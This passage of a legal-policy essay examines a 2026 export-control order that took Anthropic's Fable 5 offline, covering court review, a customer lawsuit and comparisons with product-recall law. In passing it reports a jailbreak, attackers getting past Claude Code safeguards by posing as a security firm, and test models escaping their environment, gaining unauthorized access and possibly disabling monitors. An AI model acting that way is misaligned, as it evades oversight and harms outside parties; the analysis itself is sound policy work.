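Commerce would probably reply that the owner's restrictions still apply, because a thief has no right to lift them. This is probably the better reading. Otherwise an employee could free a controlled model from the EAR by stealing it, and the developer could then export the same weights without a license. But winning the argument would mainly help the government punish the person who leaked the weights and Americans who passed them on.

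### Had Fable 5 already been published?

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion gave Anthropic "a plausible out" because it covers widely disseminated software. Fable 5 was on general release when the letter arrived, and the regulation expressly mentions subscriptions. On this view, Lutnick had tried to control a model that was already public.

Commerce has a good answer to the argument that Fable 5 was published. The regulation covers a subscription to "the published information", but Fable 5's subscribers received the model's answers. A journal subscriber gets the journal, whereas a Fable 5 subscriber never had a copy of the model to share, so the model was widely used without being published. Access was also not open to everyone, since Anthropic does not offer its models in China. The argument is weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use.

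If users of a hosted model do not receive the software, as this answer implies, it is hard to see how Anthropic exported it to them. Commerce would have to argue that answering a prompt gives the user enough of the model to count as an export but not enough to count as publication. It could try to base that argument on the answers, since Anthropic sends each one privately to a single user, but Lutnick's letter was about the models.

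The customer that sued over the letter argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. According to the Harvard Law Review, that exemption is in the emergency-powers statute behind the Treasury's sanctions, and the EAR have no equivalent. Their exclusion for published software protects similar values, but a court would have to apply it as BIS wrote it.

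### What an order cannot reach

Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the practical limits of an export order. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models for anyone to download. In tests Anthropic reported at the end of June 2026, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. While Fable 5 was offline, a foreign intelligence service with enough computing power could have run Kimi K2.7 on its own machines and got the same results.

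Commerce could not have stopped this, because a Chinese company developed Kimi and published its weights, and an American license requirement would not apply to them. Officials might have persuaded Hugging Face, an American website that hosts many open-weight models, to remove its copy, but people could still have found the model on Chinese sites and kept the copies they already had. To keep Americans from using Kimi, officials would need authority over foreign technology entering the country, because export law governs technology leaving it.

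The comparison applies only to June 2026 and to the simple vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Fable 5 was the more capable model, so withdrawing it may have denied attackers some help with harder targets. Developers of both open and hosted models have since released stronger ones.

The commentary *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* concludes that the order did little for national security because similar abilities were available elsewhere. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed online throughout the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model had completed it more often.

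But GPT-5.5 was a hosted American model, so Commerce could have sent OpenAI a letter too. It was available because officials chose not to act, whereas they had no means of withdrawing Kimi.

The commentary also argues that controls can work on chips, which are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, but not on models, which are files that anyone can send in seconds. This is true of Kimi, but Anthropic kept Fable 5 on its own servers. Who holds the copies matters much more for an export order than whether the product is physical.

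Hosting a model also lets its provider watch for attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic could discover this because the work ran through its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would not have seen the activity. An order that takes a hosted model away from attackers may therefore move some of them to models that nobody monitors.

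If someone finds a serious defect in a model whose weights an American company has published, the company can take down its download page and stop releasing new versions, as Defense Distributed did with its files. It can also publish a repaired model and ask people to switch, but users who want the defect can keep the old copy, and others may never hear about the repair. If officials ordered the company to stop distributing the model, they could block the repaired version while defective copies stayed in use.

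## Whether a court can review such an order

Answering a prompt is probably not an export, and Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies without the interagency process Congress requires. A company would normally raise these objections in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that lets federal judges set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from this kind of challenge. Other legal claims are still possible but much harder to win, and the government often lifts an order before a judge can rule.

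### The exemption from ordinary review

In a single sentence, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) provides that functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" several parts of the APA, including its rules on public notice and comment and its whole chapter on judicial review. A judge therefore cannot ask the usual questions, such as whether BIS had enough evidence or treated similar companies alike. Both questions would have been relevant to the June 12 letter, since Commerce published no evidence and left competing models online.

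Congress put nearly the same exemption in the 1979 export statute, as an older edition of the U.S. Code shows. It kept the exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018, so a court is unlikely to treat it as an oversight.

ECRA does allow ordinary court review of civil penalties. In theory, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 online, waited for BIS to fine it, and then argued in court that it had exported nothing. But few companies would risk the penalties for illegal exports to test the legal definition of an export.

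### An appeal inside the Commerce Department

Under Part 756 of the EAR, a person directly harmed by a BIS action has 45 days to file an administrative appeal with the Under Secretary who runs the agency. The action stays in force in the meantime unless the Under Secretary suspends it. In June 2026 the Under Secretary was Kessler, so Anthropic would have been asking him to overrule a letter signed by his superior, Lutnick. No public account mentions such an appeal, and Lutnick lifted the requirement well before the 45 days were up.

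### Claims that BIS exceeded its powers

A company can still sue on the ground that BIS acted ultra vires ("beyond its powers"). Judges heard such claims long before the APA, and ECRA does not expressly bar them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided two such cases about ECRA in July 2022, both in the government's favor.

FedEx brought one such case. BIS had accused it of helping customers ship goods without the required licenses, and FedEx had settled twice, for $370,000 and then $500,000. It then sued, arguing that BIS could not hold it liable for violations it did not know about. FedEx wanted the court to apply a less demanding test because Congress had withdrawn only APA review. Judge Patricia Millett refused in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), writing that a challenger must show that the agency "plainly and openly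 crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

The other case came from a spinning mill in Xinjiang that BIS had put on its Entity List over forced labor, which the company denied. Judge Gregory Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, set out what a challenger has to prove:

- Congress has not expressly barred review of the claim.
- The challenger has no other procedure for getting it reviewed.
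- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and acted "contrary to a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory".

In the FedEx case, the government accepted that the company had met the first two requirements. A challenge to a BIS order therefore usually depends on showing that BIS violated a clear prohibition.

Changji argued that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) did not allow the Secretary to put it on the Entity List over human rights, because the Entity List provision refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism and does not mention human rights. Judge Katsas answered that the catch-all at the end of the Secretary's powers allows any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. He reasoned that protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and that Congress did not prohibit such listings by leaving human rights out of one provision.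 The court left the company on the list while its lawsuit continued.

### The June 12 letter under this test

Many of the limits that Lutnick arguably broke are in BIS's own regulations. The EAR define "release", exclude object code from deemed exports, and allow military-intelligence letters only for "specific" exports. Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can ever support an ultra vires claim. He reasoned that courts enforce limits on an agency because Congress presumably wants them to, and that this rationale does not easily apply to limits an agency sets for itself. If he is right, a company could lose even if it showed that Lutnick had misread the EAR.

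A claim about hosted access would have to rest on ECRA's own definition of an export, which closely resembles the one in the EAR. Anthropic could argue that answering a prompt falls outside that definition, and a court conducting ordinary review might well agree. But Congress introduced the definition with the word "includes", which leaves room for other kinds of export, and did not expressly exclude the use of a hosted model. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act would not help Anthropic much either, since Changji also pointed to a pending bill and the court gave it no weight.

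A court is more willing to examine Commerce's use of the emerging-technology section, which is also the weaker legal basis for the letter. Unless the agencies had already identified these models, acting without the required interagency process comes close to violating a specific command. This argument still might not be enough to defeat the letter, because Lutnick also cited the military-intelligence rule, and the limits on that rule are mostly in the regulations.

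One advantage for a challenger in any such case would be an earlier decision, noted by Millett, which held that an agency defending against an ultra vires claim must rely on the reasons it gave when it acted. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Government lawyers could not easily have replaced that reason with the argument that Fable 5 needed a better safeguard.

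*Changji* would also help Commerce defend a direct order to patch a model under the catch-all. Congress did not list such a power, which counts against Commerce, but Katsas gave little weight to inferences from omission, which his court has called "a feeble helper" in cases about agencies. Nothing in ECRA expressly forbids BIS to order a repair. The best argument against such an order is that the catch-all covers only what is necessary to carry out the act, whose purposes include human rights but not the safety of American users. A court might therefore uphold a patch meant to stop foreign attackers and reject one meant to protect American users.

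### Constitutional claims

The Supreme Court does not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress made that clear, and ECRA has no language that clearly bars them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests how two such claims might fare.

One possible ground for challenging such an order is due process, the right to notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Katsas, writing for the court, found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a fair chance to contest them. Anthropic says Commerce did less in June, when it gave no details of its security concern.

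Anthropic would first have to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic's American business is more likely to qualify, but the letter did not legally require the company to stop serving Americans in the United States.

The other claim is retaliation for speech, which federal judge Rita Lin accepted in a separate case about the Pentagon's measures. In her August 27 order (Northern District of California, 2026), she acknowledged that the government is owed deference on national security but found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, the D.C. Circuit concluded instead that the Pentagon had acted because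 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.

A retaliation claim about Fable 5 would be harder to prove, because Amazon had reported an actual jailbreak and officials soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Anthropic could point to the earlier hostility and to the competing models that stayed online, though officials had an explanation for why those models did.

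The law here may still change. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, reports that Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing. He predicts that the full court will take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive.

### The case for deference

Judges have good reasons to be cautious about overturning export controls. They see one dispute at a time and only the evidence the two parties choose to present, while officials can draw on intelligence about what foreign services are trying to obtain. That intelligence may be too secret to show to the company, and it can change within days. A judge who wrongly lifts a control may also do permanent harm, because nobody can take back a capability that a foreign military has acquired.

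The Constitution gives foreign affairs and defense mainly to the President and Congress, and with ECRA the two acted together. Congress decided that certain exports threaten the country, told the executive to control them, and withdrew ordinary judicial review. Millett wrote that the act regulates items that could pose "a grave risk to our national security" in the wrong hands. In her view, courts therefore owe substantial deference to Commerce's judgments, including its reading of the statute. This adds to the deference the ultra vires test already requires. Voters and Congress can still hold officials to account, as members of the House tried to do when they questioned Kessler in July.

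For the June 12 letter, the government's argument is strongest on the finding of risk. Judges are poorly placed to assess how likely Russian military intelligence was to use Fable 5 through a false account, or how much harm it could have done. The government could also argue that the emergency was new, that officials had little time, and that Lutnick narrowed and then lifted the requirement as soon as he learned more.

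The argument is weaker on whether a prompt and its answer are an export. That depends on what Congress meant by "export", which secret intelligence would not help a court decide. Deference also presupposes that officials exercised some judgment, so it would matter whether anyone in the government had assessed the military-intelligence risk before Lutnick signed. Kessler said there had been an evaluation, but a court would probably want to see it, if only in private.

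Congress has sometimes allowed more judicial review, even for urgent security decisions. Under the supply-chain statute that the Pentagon used, an agency head must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The affected company can then petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic obtained a court decision under that statute, although it lost.

### Recent Supreme Court decisions

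In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney (2025) argues in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that the decision is especially worrying for agencies that depend on broad terms, as BIS does when it uses "national security" to justify adding foreign companies to the Entity List.

*Loper Bright* probably makes less difference to BIS than it might appear to. The Court based the decision on the APA's chapter on judicial review, from which ECRA exempts BIS. The D.C. Circuit had also deliberately made the ultra vires test harder to meet than the old *Chevron* rule, so the end of *Chevron* does not automatically loosen that test. A challenger can still argue that judges should now interpret ECRA for themselves before asking whether BIS plainly violated it.

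A year later, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court repeated that an ultra vires claim requires the violation of a specific statutory prohibition. It also adopted the D.C. Circuit's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. Anthropic could have sued in California, where the D.C. Circuit's decisions are not binding, but the Supreme Court's decision would have applied there too.

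The Court's tariff decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), is more helpful to challengers. It held that the emergency-powers statute, which lets the President "regulate" imports, does not authorize him to impose tariffs. A company could argue that the power to license exports likewise does not include the power to take a product away from Americans. Commerce would answer that Congress expressly gave it control over exports in ECRA, and that Lutnick had required only a license. The ruling would be more useful against an order that explicitly required a company to withdraw or repair a model.

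### Legion's lawsuit

The one known lawsuit over the June 12 letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its development team includes Canadians working from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". In a passage quoted by Business Today (2026), Legion said that every day without the models disrupted its product and sidelined its engineers.

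Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case. It alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, the emergency-powers statute and the APA, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

ECRA's exemption would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim. Lutnick had not relied on the emergency-powers statute, which was a problem for the claim under that statute, including the argument about "informational materials". Legion's best chance was probably to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its authority under ECRA.

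Legion was a better plaintiff than most American customers because it had Canadian developers. It could say that the order was aimed at its own employees, while a firm with only American staff in the United States would have had to explain why it was suing the government when Anthropic had cut it off. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while testing the models, but a foreign government body is unlikely to sue an ally over an order that might end in days.

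To get an injunction, Legion would have needed to show that it was likely to win, that waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. The harm was its strongest point, but in April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while that case continued. As quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime. Commerce could have made a similar argument, though Legion would have replied that it wanted to write legal software, not supply the armed forces.

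No judge ruled on these questions. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, eight days after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, has published commentary on the episode that is critical of the government. In the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

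### Orders that end before a ruling

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If the government gives the plaintiff what it wanted, the case usually becomes moot and the judge dismisses it. Lutnick's license requirement lasted 18 days, less than the 60 days the government normally has to answer a complaint.

A case can become moot even after a court has ruled on it. United States Ordnance, an American arms manufacturer, sued the State Department in 2005 over a policy of denying its applications for export licenses. A trial judge ruled in 2006, and the company appealed. On April 6, 2007, the department wrote that it would end the policy in 14 days and go back to deciding the applications one by one. The following month, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the trial judge's decision (*United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State*, 2007). The litigation therefore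 left no ruling on whether courts could review such denials under the APA.

A lawsuit can continue if the defendant stopped voluntarily and could start again. United States Ordnance tried to use this exception, but the court saw no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its conduct. Legion would have had a stronger argument, because Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the requirement. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a man to continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List. Officials had promised not to relist him based on what they then knew, but the Court held that this promise was not enough to show that they wouldn't do so in the future.

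Another exception covers disputes that always end too soon to be litigated, if the same plaintiff is likely to face the same problem again. An 18-day requirement is short enough, but Legion would still have had to persuade a judge that Commerce was likely to cut off its access again. It would also have had to pay legal fees after the product was already back in service.

### Why the recipient may prefer to negotiate

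Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling but never asked for one. The Next Web reported that when Legion sued, Anthropic referred reporters to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to settle the matter quickly. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, so it was not afraid of litigation.

Those cases show how slow a court challenge would have been. Anthropic went to court against the Pentagon in March, and although the D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite its part of the dispute, it didn't rule until late September, when Anthropic lost. Negotiation brought Fable 5, the company's newest public model, back online in less than three weeks. On a timetable like the Pentagon case's, it would have stayed offline until around the end of the year unless a judge suspended the order first.

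A company that sues also has to keep dealing with the agency. BIS decides whether Anthropic's foreign engineers need licenses, and officials had made clear they wanted a say in future releases. A lawsuit could have widened the dispute from one jailbreak to every later model. If Anthropic had lost, a ruling that hosted access is an export would have applied to the whole industry.

The government can have its own reasons to settle early. If Lutnick had kept the requirement in place and lost in court, the ruling could have limited what BIS may do to every other AI company. By lifting it, he gave up a restriction that officials no longer thought necessary and kept the legal theory available for future orders.

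Settlements can also bar later review. When FedEx paid its two penalties, it agreed not to contest either settlement in court, so its later lawsuit could only challenge BIS's general interpretation of its rule. Nobody has reported that Anthropic signed such a waiver in June. A waiver may have been unnecessary, because suing over the letter after July 1 would have jeopardized the terms on which Lutnick had withdrawn it.

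## Export control compared with a power to recall unsafe products

Within a day of the June 12 letter, Just Security published Justin Hendrix's article *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. "Recall" describes what users experienced, since a product they had been using disappeared, but Lutnick's order lacked most elements of the recall powers that American law provides for cars, food, toys and other goods.

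### How a vehicle recall works

Cars are a useful comparison because they stay in use for years, run a lot of software, and often get repairs over the internet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, enforces a 1966 safety law that Congress strengthened in 1974 by making manufacturers pay for repairs.

The law covers defects that create an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The D.C. Circuit made this standard more exact in a 1975 case about wheels that had broken on General Motors pickup trucks, some of which had been overloaded by their owners. It held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, and that failures from foreseeable misuse count. A jailbreak is also foreseeable misuse, so under a similar standard for AI, Anthropic could not have escaped responsibility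 by blaming the people who got past Fable 5's safeguards. But the government would have needed more than one demonstration of a jailbreak.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and notify owners. Most recalls begin this way. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA investigates, announces an initial decision and makes the supporting information available. The manufacturer and the public can then present evidence before the agency makes a final decision and orders a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to prove the defect in federal court.

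The manufacturer must then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, usually at no cost to the owner. Dealers may not sell new vehicles with the defect until they are fixed. Owners can normally keep driving in the meantime, although for the most dangerous defects the manufacturer tells them to stop.

A recall can consist entirely of a software update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to make drivers pay attention. Tesla remotely installed an update that added warnings and checks. Like Anthropic's new classifier, the update made misuse harder and left the main product in place.

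In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this repair was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it. The agency also noted that drivers had to opt in to one part of the update and could easily reverse it. Lutnick's letter of June 30, 2026 similarly left unclear how long Anthropic must keep its new classifier.

### The June order part by part

The table compares what vehicle law provides with what Lutnick's order provided.

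| Part of a recall | Vehicle recall | June 2026 export order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Unreasonable risk to safety | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Finding on evidence | NHTSA makes its supporting information available | Commerce published no evidence |
| Notice and hearing | The manufacturer can respond before a final order | Officials telephoned, and the letter took effect at once |
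| Duty to repair | Free repair, replacement or refund | None in the published passages |
| Return to market | Dealers can sell a vehicle once it is repaired | Lutnick decided, without published criteria |

The order's legal standard concerned who might receive the model. A model that harmed thousands of Americans might not meet that standard, while a safe model could if foreign military intelligence would find it useful.

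In one respect, the government checked Anthropic's repair more thoroughly than NHTSA usually checks a carmaker's. CAISI and the NSA tested the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, whereas a carmaker normally designs its own repair and NHTSA steps in later if the repair seems inadequate. But this testing resulted from negotiation, and no rule about repairs would have stopped Lutnick from accepting a weaker patch or keeping the license requirement after a good one.

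The two powers also have almost opposite immediate effects. A vehicle recall requires the manufacturer to repair a product that mostly stays in use, whereas the June order took the product out of use and did not require anyone to repair it.

### Four defects

Export control is best suited to a defect such as a jailbreak in a hosted model that helps foreign hackers find and exploit weaknesses in American computer systems. If hosted access is an export, BIS can require a license for every foreign user. However, a provider with good identity checks could block unlicensed foreign users and still leave the jailbreak unrepaired for users in the United States.

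If the model gave people in the United States the wrong dose for a common heart medicine, an export order would not cover the defect, because the victims are not foreign recipients and bad medical advice is unrelated to foreign military intelligence. A procedure like NHTSA's would be much closer to what these patients need, because it covers ordinary injuries to users and ends in a repair. Injured patients might sue the provider, and a state attorney general might act under consumer law, but neither would be a federal recall.

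The third model helps any user who asks for help making a biological weapon. Keeping items out of weapons programs is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and the EAR have special controls on chemical and biological weapons, so BIS would have a stronger legal basis than it had in June. But an export order would not stop a terrorist in Ohio from using the model, and a disease released there could spread abroad. Criminal law punishes people who knowingly develop such weapons, but it provides no procedure for taking a defective model off the market.

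The fourth defect is that a model acts beyond its developer's control inside the developer's own network. It might copy itself to other machines or disable the software that monitors it. Nobody abroad has received anything, so there is no export to license. An is-informed letter would mainly require licenses for the company's foreign engineers, including some who might be needed to regain control. If the model copied its weights to a server in another country, controlled technology would have left the United States, but a license requirement cannot deter a transfer that nobody at the company chose to make.

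Defects of this kind have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a restricted environment and hacked the model-hosting website Hugging Face. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an op-ed on the congressman's website, describes the models as roaming the internet unchecked for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies after a contractor mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Stopping foreign customers from using the models would not have helped in any of these cases.

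An ordinary recall would not have helped either. Vehicle recall law assumes the manufacturer has sold the product or offered it for sale, but an internal model may be dangerous before it has any customers. A recall law for AI would therefore also have to cover testing and internal use.

### Kaspersky and TikTok

The United States has forced software off its own market before, but it did so because of who controlled the software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, from supplying antivirus and similar products to Americans. It acted under an emergency-powers statute and a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers both these rules and export controls, concluded that the Russian government could make Kaspersky hand over customers' data or use its software to install malware.

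The ban required Kaspersky to stop making new sales on July 20 and stop sending updates on September 29. Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognize new threats, so existing copies would become less safe every week. Commerce intended this to give people a reason to switch, but it did not punish individuals who kept using the product. Before the cutoff, Kaspersky arranged for another company's product, UltraAV, to replace its own on many American customers' computers, and some of them were alarmed to find a program they had not chosen.

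Commerce's action against Kaspersky was procedurally closer to a recall than the June 12 letter was. Commerce first sent Kaspersky an initial determination, and the company could respond and propose ways to reduce the risk. Commerce rejected the proposals and published its final determination, which gave about three months' notice before updates stopped. But Commerce did not ask Kaspersky to repair a defect, because no patch would have put the company outside Russian jurisdiction.

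The power covers technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, so Commerce could not have used it against Anthropic. Commerce might be able to use it against American companies that offer a Chinese model such as Kimi, which an export order cannot reach. Open-weight copies would still remain on people's computers. The emergency-powers statute also exempts "informational materials", and a court would have to decide whether published weights qualify.

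Congress itself restricted TikTok through a law passed in April 2024. The law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States from January 19, 2025 unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users.

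TikTok went dark for American users for less than a day. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the deadline, until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese ownership took over the American business in January 2026. The statute allowed a return to the market only after a change of owner, so a safer recommendation algorithm would not have been enough. The case is good authority that Congress can force a popular hosted service to close or change. It gives less support to an official who wants to do so by letter, because the Court relied heavily on Congress's judgment and on a statute written for the purpose.

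### The European power

The European Union's AI Act is much closer to a recall law for models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

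The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Systemic risks come from the most capable models and can affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The evaluators can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. This arrangement resembles the bargain between Lutnick and Anthropic, except that breaking a binding commitment is itself a violation.

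The power includes most parts of a recall, although the criteria for choosing between a repair and a withdrawal are broad. Its main limits are on where and when it applies. A withdrawal from the EU market would not require Anthropic to repair the model for American users. The Act mainly covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that the developer only uses internally.

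Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, too late for the June dispute. By early December, they had been in force for only four months, and there was no well-known case of a model recall under them.

### Why officials might still choose export control

Speed is the most obvious reason to use export control rather than a recall power. NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, and the recall came more than two years later. Lutnick acted about a day after the Amazon report reached Bessent. Delay matters because an attacker can use a jailbreak thousands of times in the hours it takes to arrange a hearing, and nobody can take back an answer that explains how to break into a hospital's network.

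But a law can allow an emergency order first and a hearing soon afterward. Under a 2011 food-safety law, the Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing dangerous food immediately if the company has refused to do so voluntarily. The agency must then offer a hearing within two days. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that officials likewise have to block a dangerous AI model first and argue about it later. He thinks the use of export control against Fable 5 did this in "a terrible ad hoc fashion" and permanently damaged relations with allies.

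Officials may also want to keep the problem secret, because if the government published the details of a jailbreak before the developer had a patch, it would show attackers how to use it. An is-informed letter allows this secrecy because it is private. A vehicle recall has to be public because owners need to know about the repair, but users of a hosted model receive a patch without doing anything.

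This is a good reason to keep the technique secret for a while, but not to withhold the legal standard or the conditions for lifting an order. An order that takes a popular product offline is also hard to keep secret. Anthropic announced the June 12 order the same evening, so attackers knew that Fable 5 had a weakness. Customers were not told what would bring it back.

Finally, officials may have no other law to use. Congress had not passed a statute that would let Lutnick order a recall, and if Sacks's account is right, the administration had already tried asking. Someone who believes that a model is about to help a foreign army may reasonably prefer a legally doubtful power to none. But the lack of a better law does not broaden the export statute, and it was partly the administration's own choice. The R Street Institute points out that two weeks before the order, the president had replaced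 a planned 90-day review window for frontier models with a 30-day one, after industry leaders objected that the longer review would slow development.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain most often that the June order had no standard. Rozenshtein called it "a standardless export letter", and the R Street Institute warned that arbitrary-looking rules encourage companies to game them or comply selectively. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the four members who questioned Lutnick in June, made a related point in *AI is already too powerful* (August 2026). He called the order "a blunt trade instrument" and wrote that it offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

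Defenders of the order can correctly point out that "unreasonable risk" was also vague when Congress wrote it into vehicle law, and that the first case of a new danger always comes before detailed rules. But NHTSA's standard became clearer because the agency published its reasons and courts reviewed some of its decisions. A private letter that officials withdraw after 18 days gives the next company much less guidance.

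A second complaint is that Anthropic lost its newest models while competitors with similar weaknesses kept theirs online. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Officials replied that the other models were less capable. NHTSA also does not have to investigate every carmaker before it recalls one company's cars. But when NHTSA publishes its evidence, competitors and the public can see whether other cars have the same defect. Commerce did not give anyone the information needed to make that comparison, which matters more when the company receiving the order is already in a dispute with the government.

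The order also took the models away from cybersecurity defenders. R Street quotes a researcher in the field who said that if national defense was the goal, the government had scored "an own goal". One can reply that any withdrawal hurts legitimate users, and that a few weeks without a model may be justified if it keeps the model from a foreign military. This argument is reasonable if the danger is severe and can't be contained another way. It is weaker if officials could have limited the affected feature or let verified defenders use the models, as they did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

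R Street adds that unexplained shutdowns make American models a liability for other countries. A recall law would only partly solve this problem. A recalled model would still disappear abroad, but foreign customers could read the grounds for the recall and judge how likely it was to happen again.

### The FRONTIER Act

Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a recall law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

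The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions or the risk had passed. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

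The bill therefore has almost every part of a recall, but its threshold is much higher than NHTSA's. A catastrophic risk means that the model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help with certain weapons that is "not otherwise publicly available", committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

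If Anthropic's evidence is right, the Amazon jailbreak would not have met this test, because weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. If Commerce disagreed, it would have had to put its finding in writing and defend it at a hearing. A model that recommended the wrong dose of heart medicine would not meet the test even if many people died as a result, because bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

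The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for giving the government a lot of information but letting it act only on large events. Developers would have to report some incidents in which nobody was harmed, normally within 72 hours, but an early warning might not justify an emergency order. The bill would also leave the decision with the Secretary of Commerce, who sent the June 12 letter, so anyone worried about political favoritism would have to rely on the hearing and the courts.

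Section 8 of the bill would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June 12 letter, because Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A Secretary who could not meet the Section 8 standard might send another such letter, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against models already in service.

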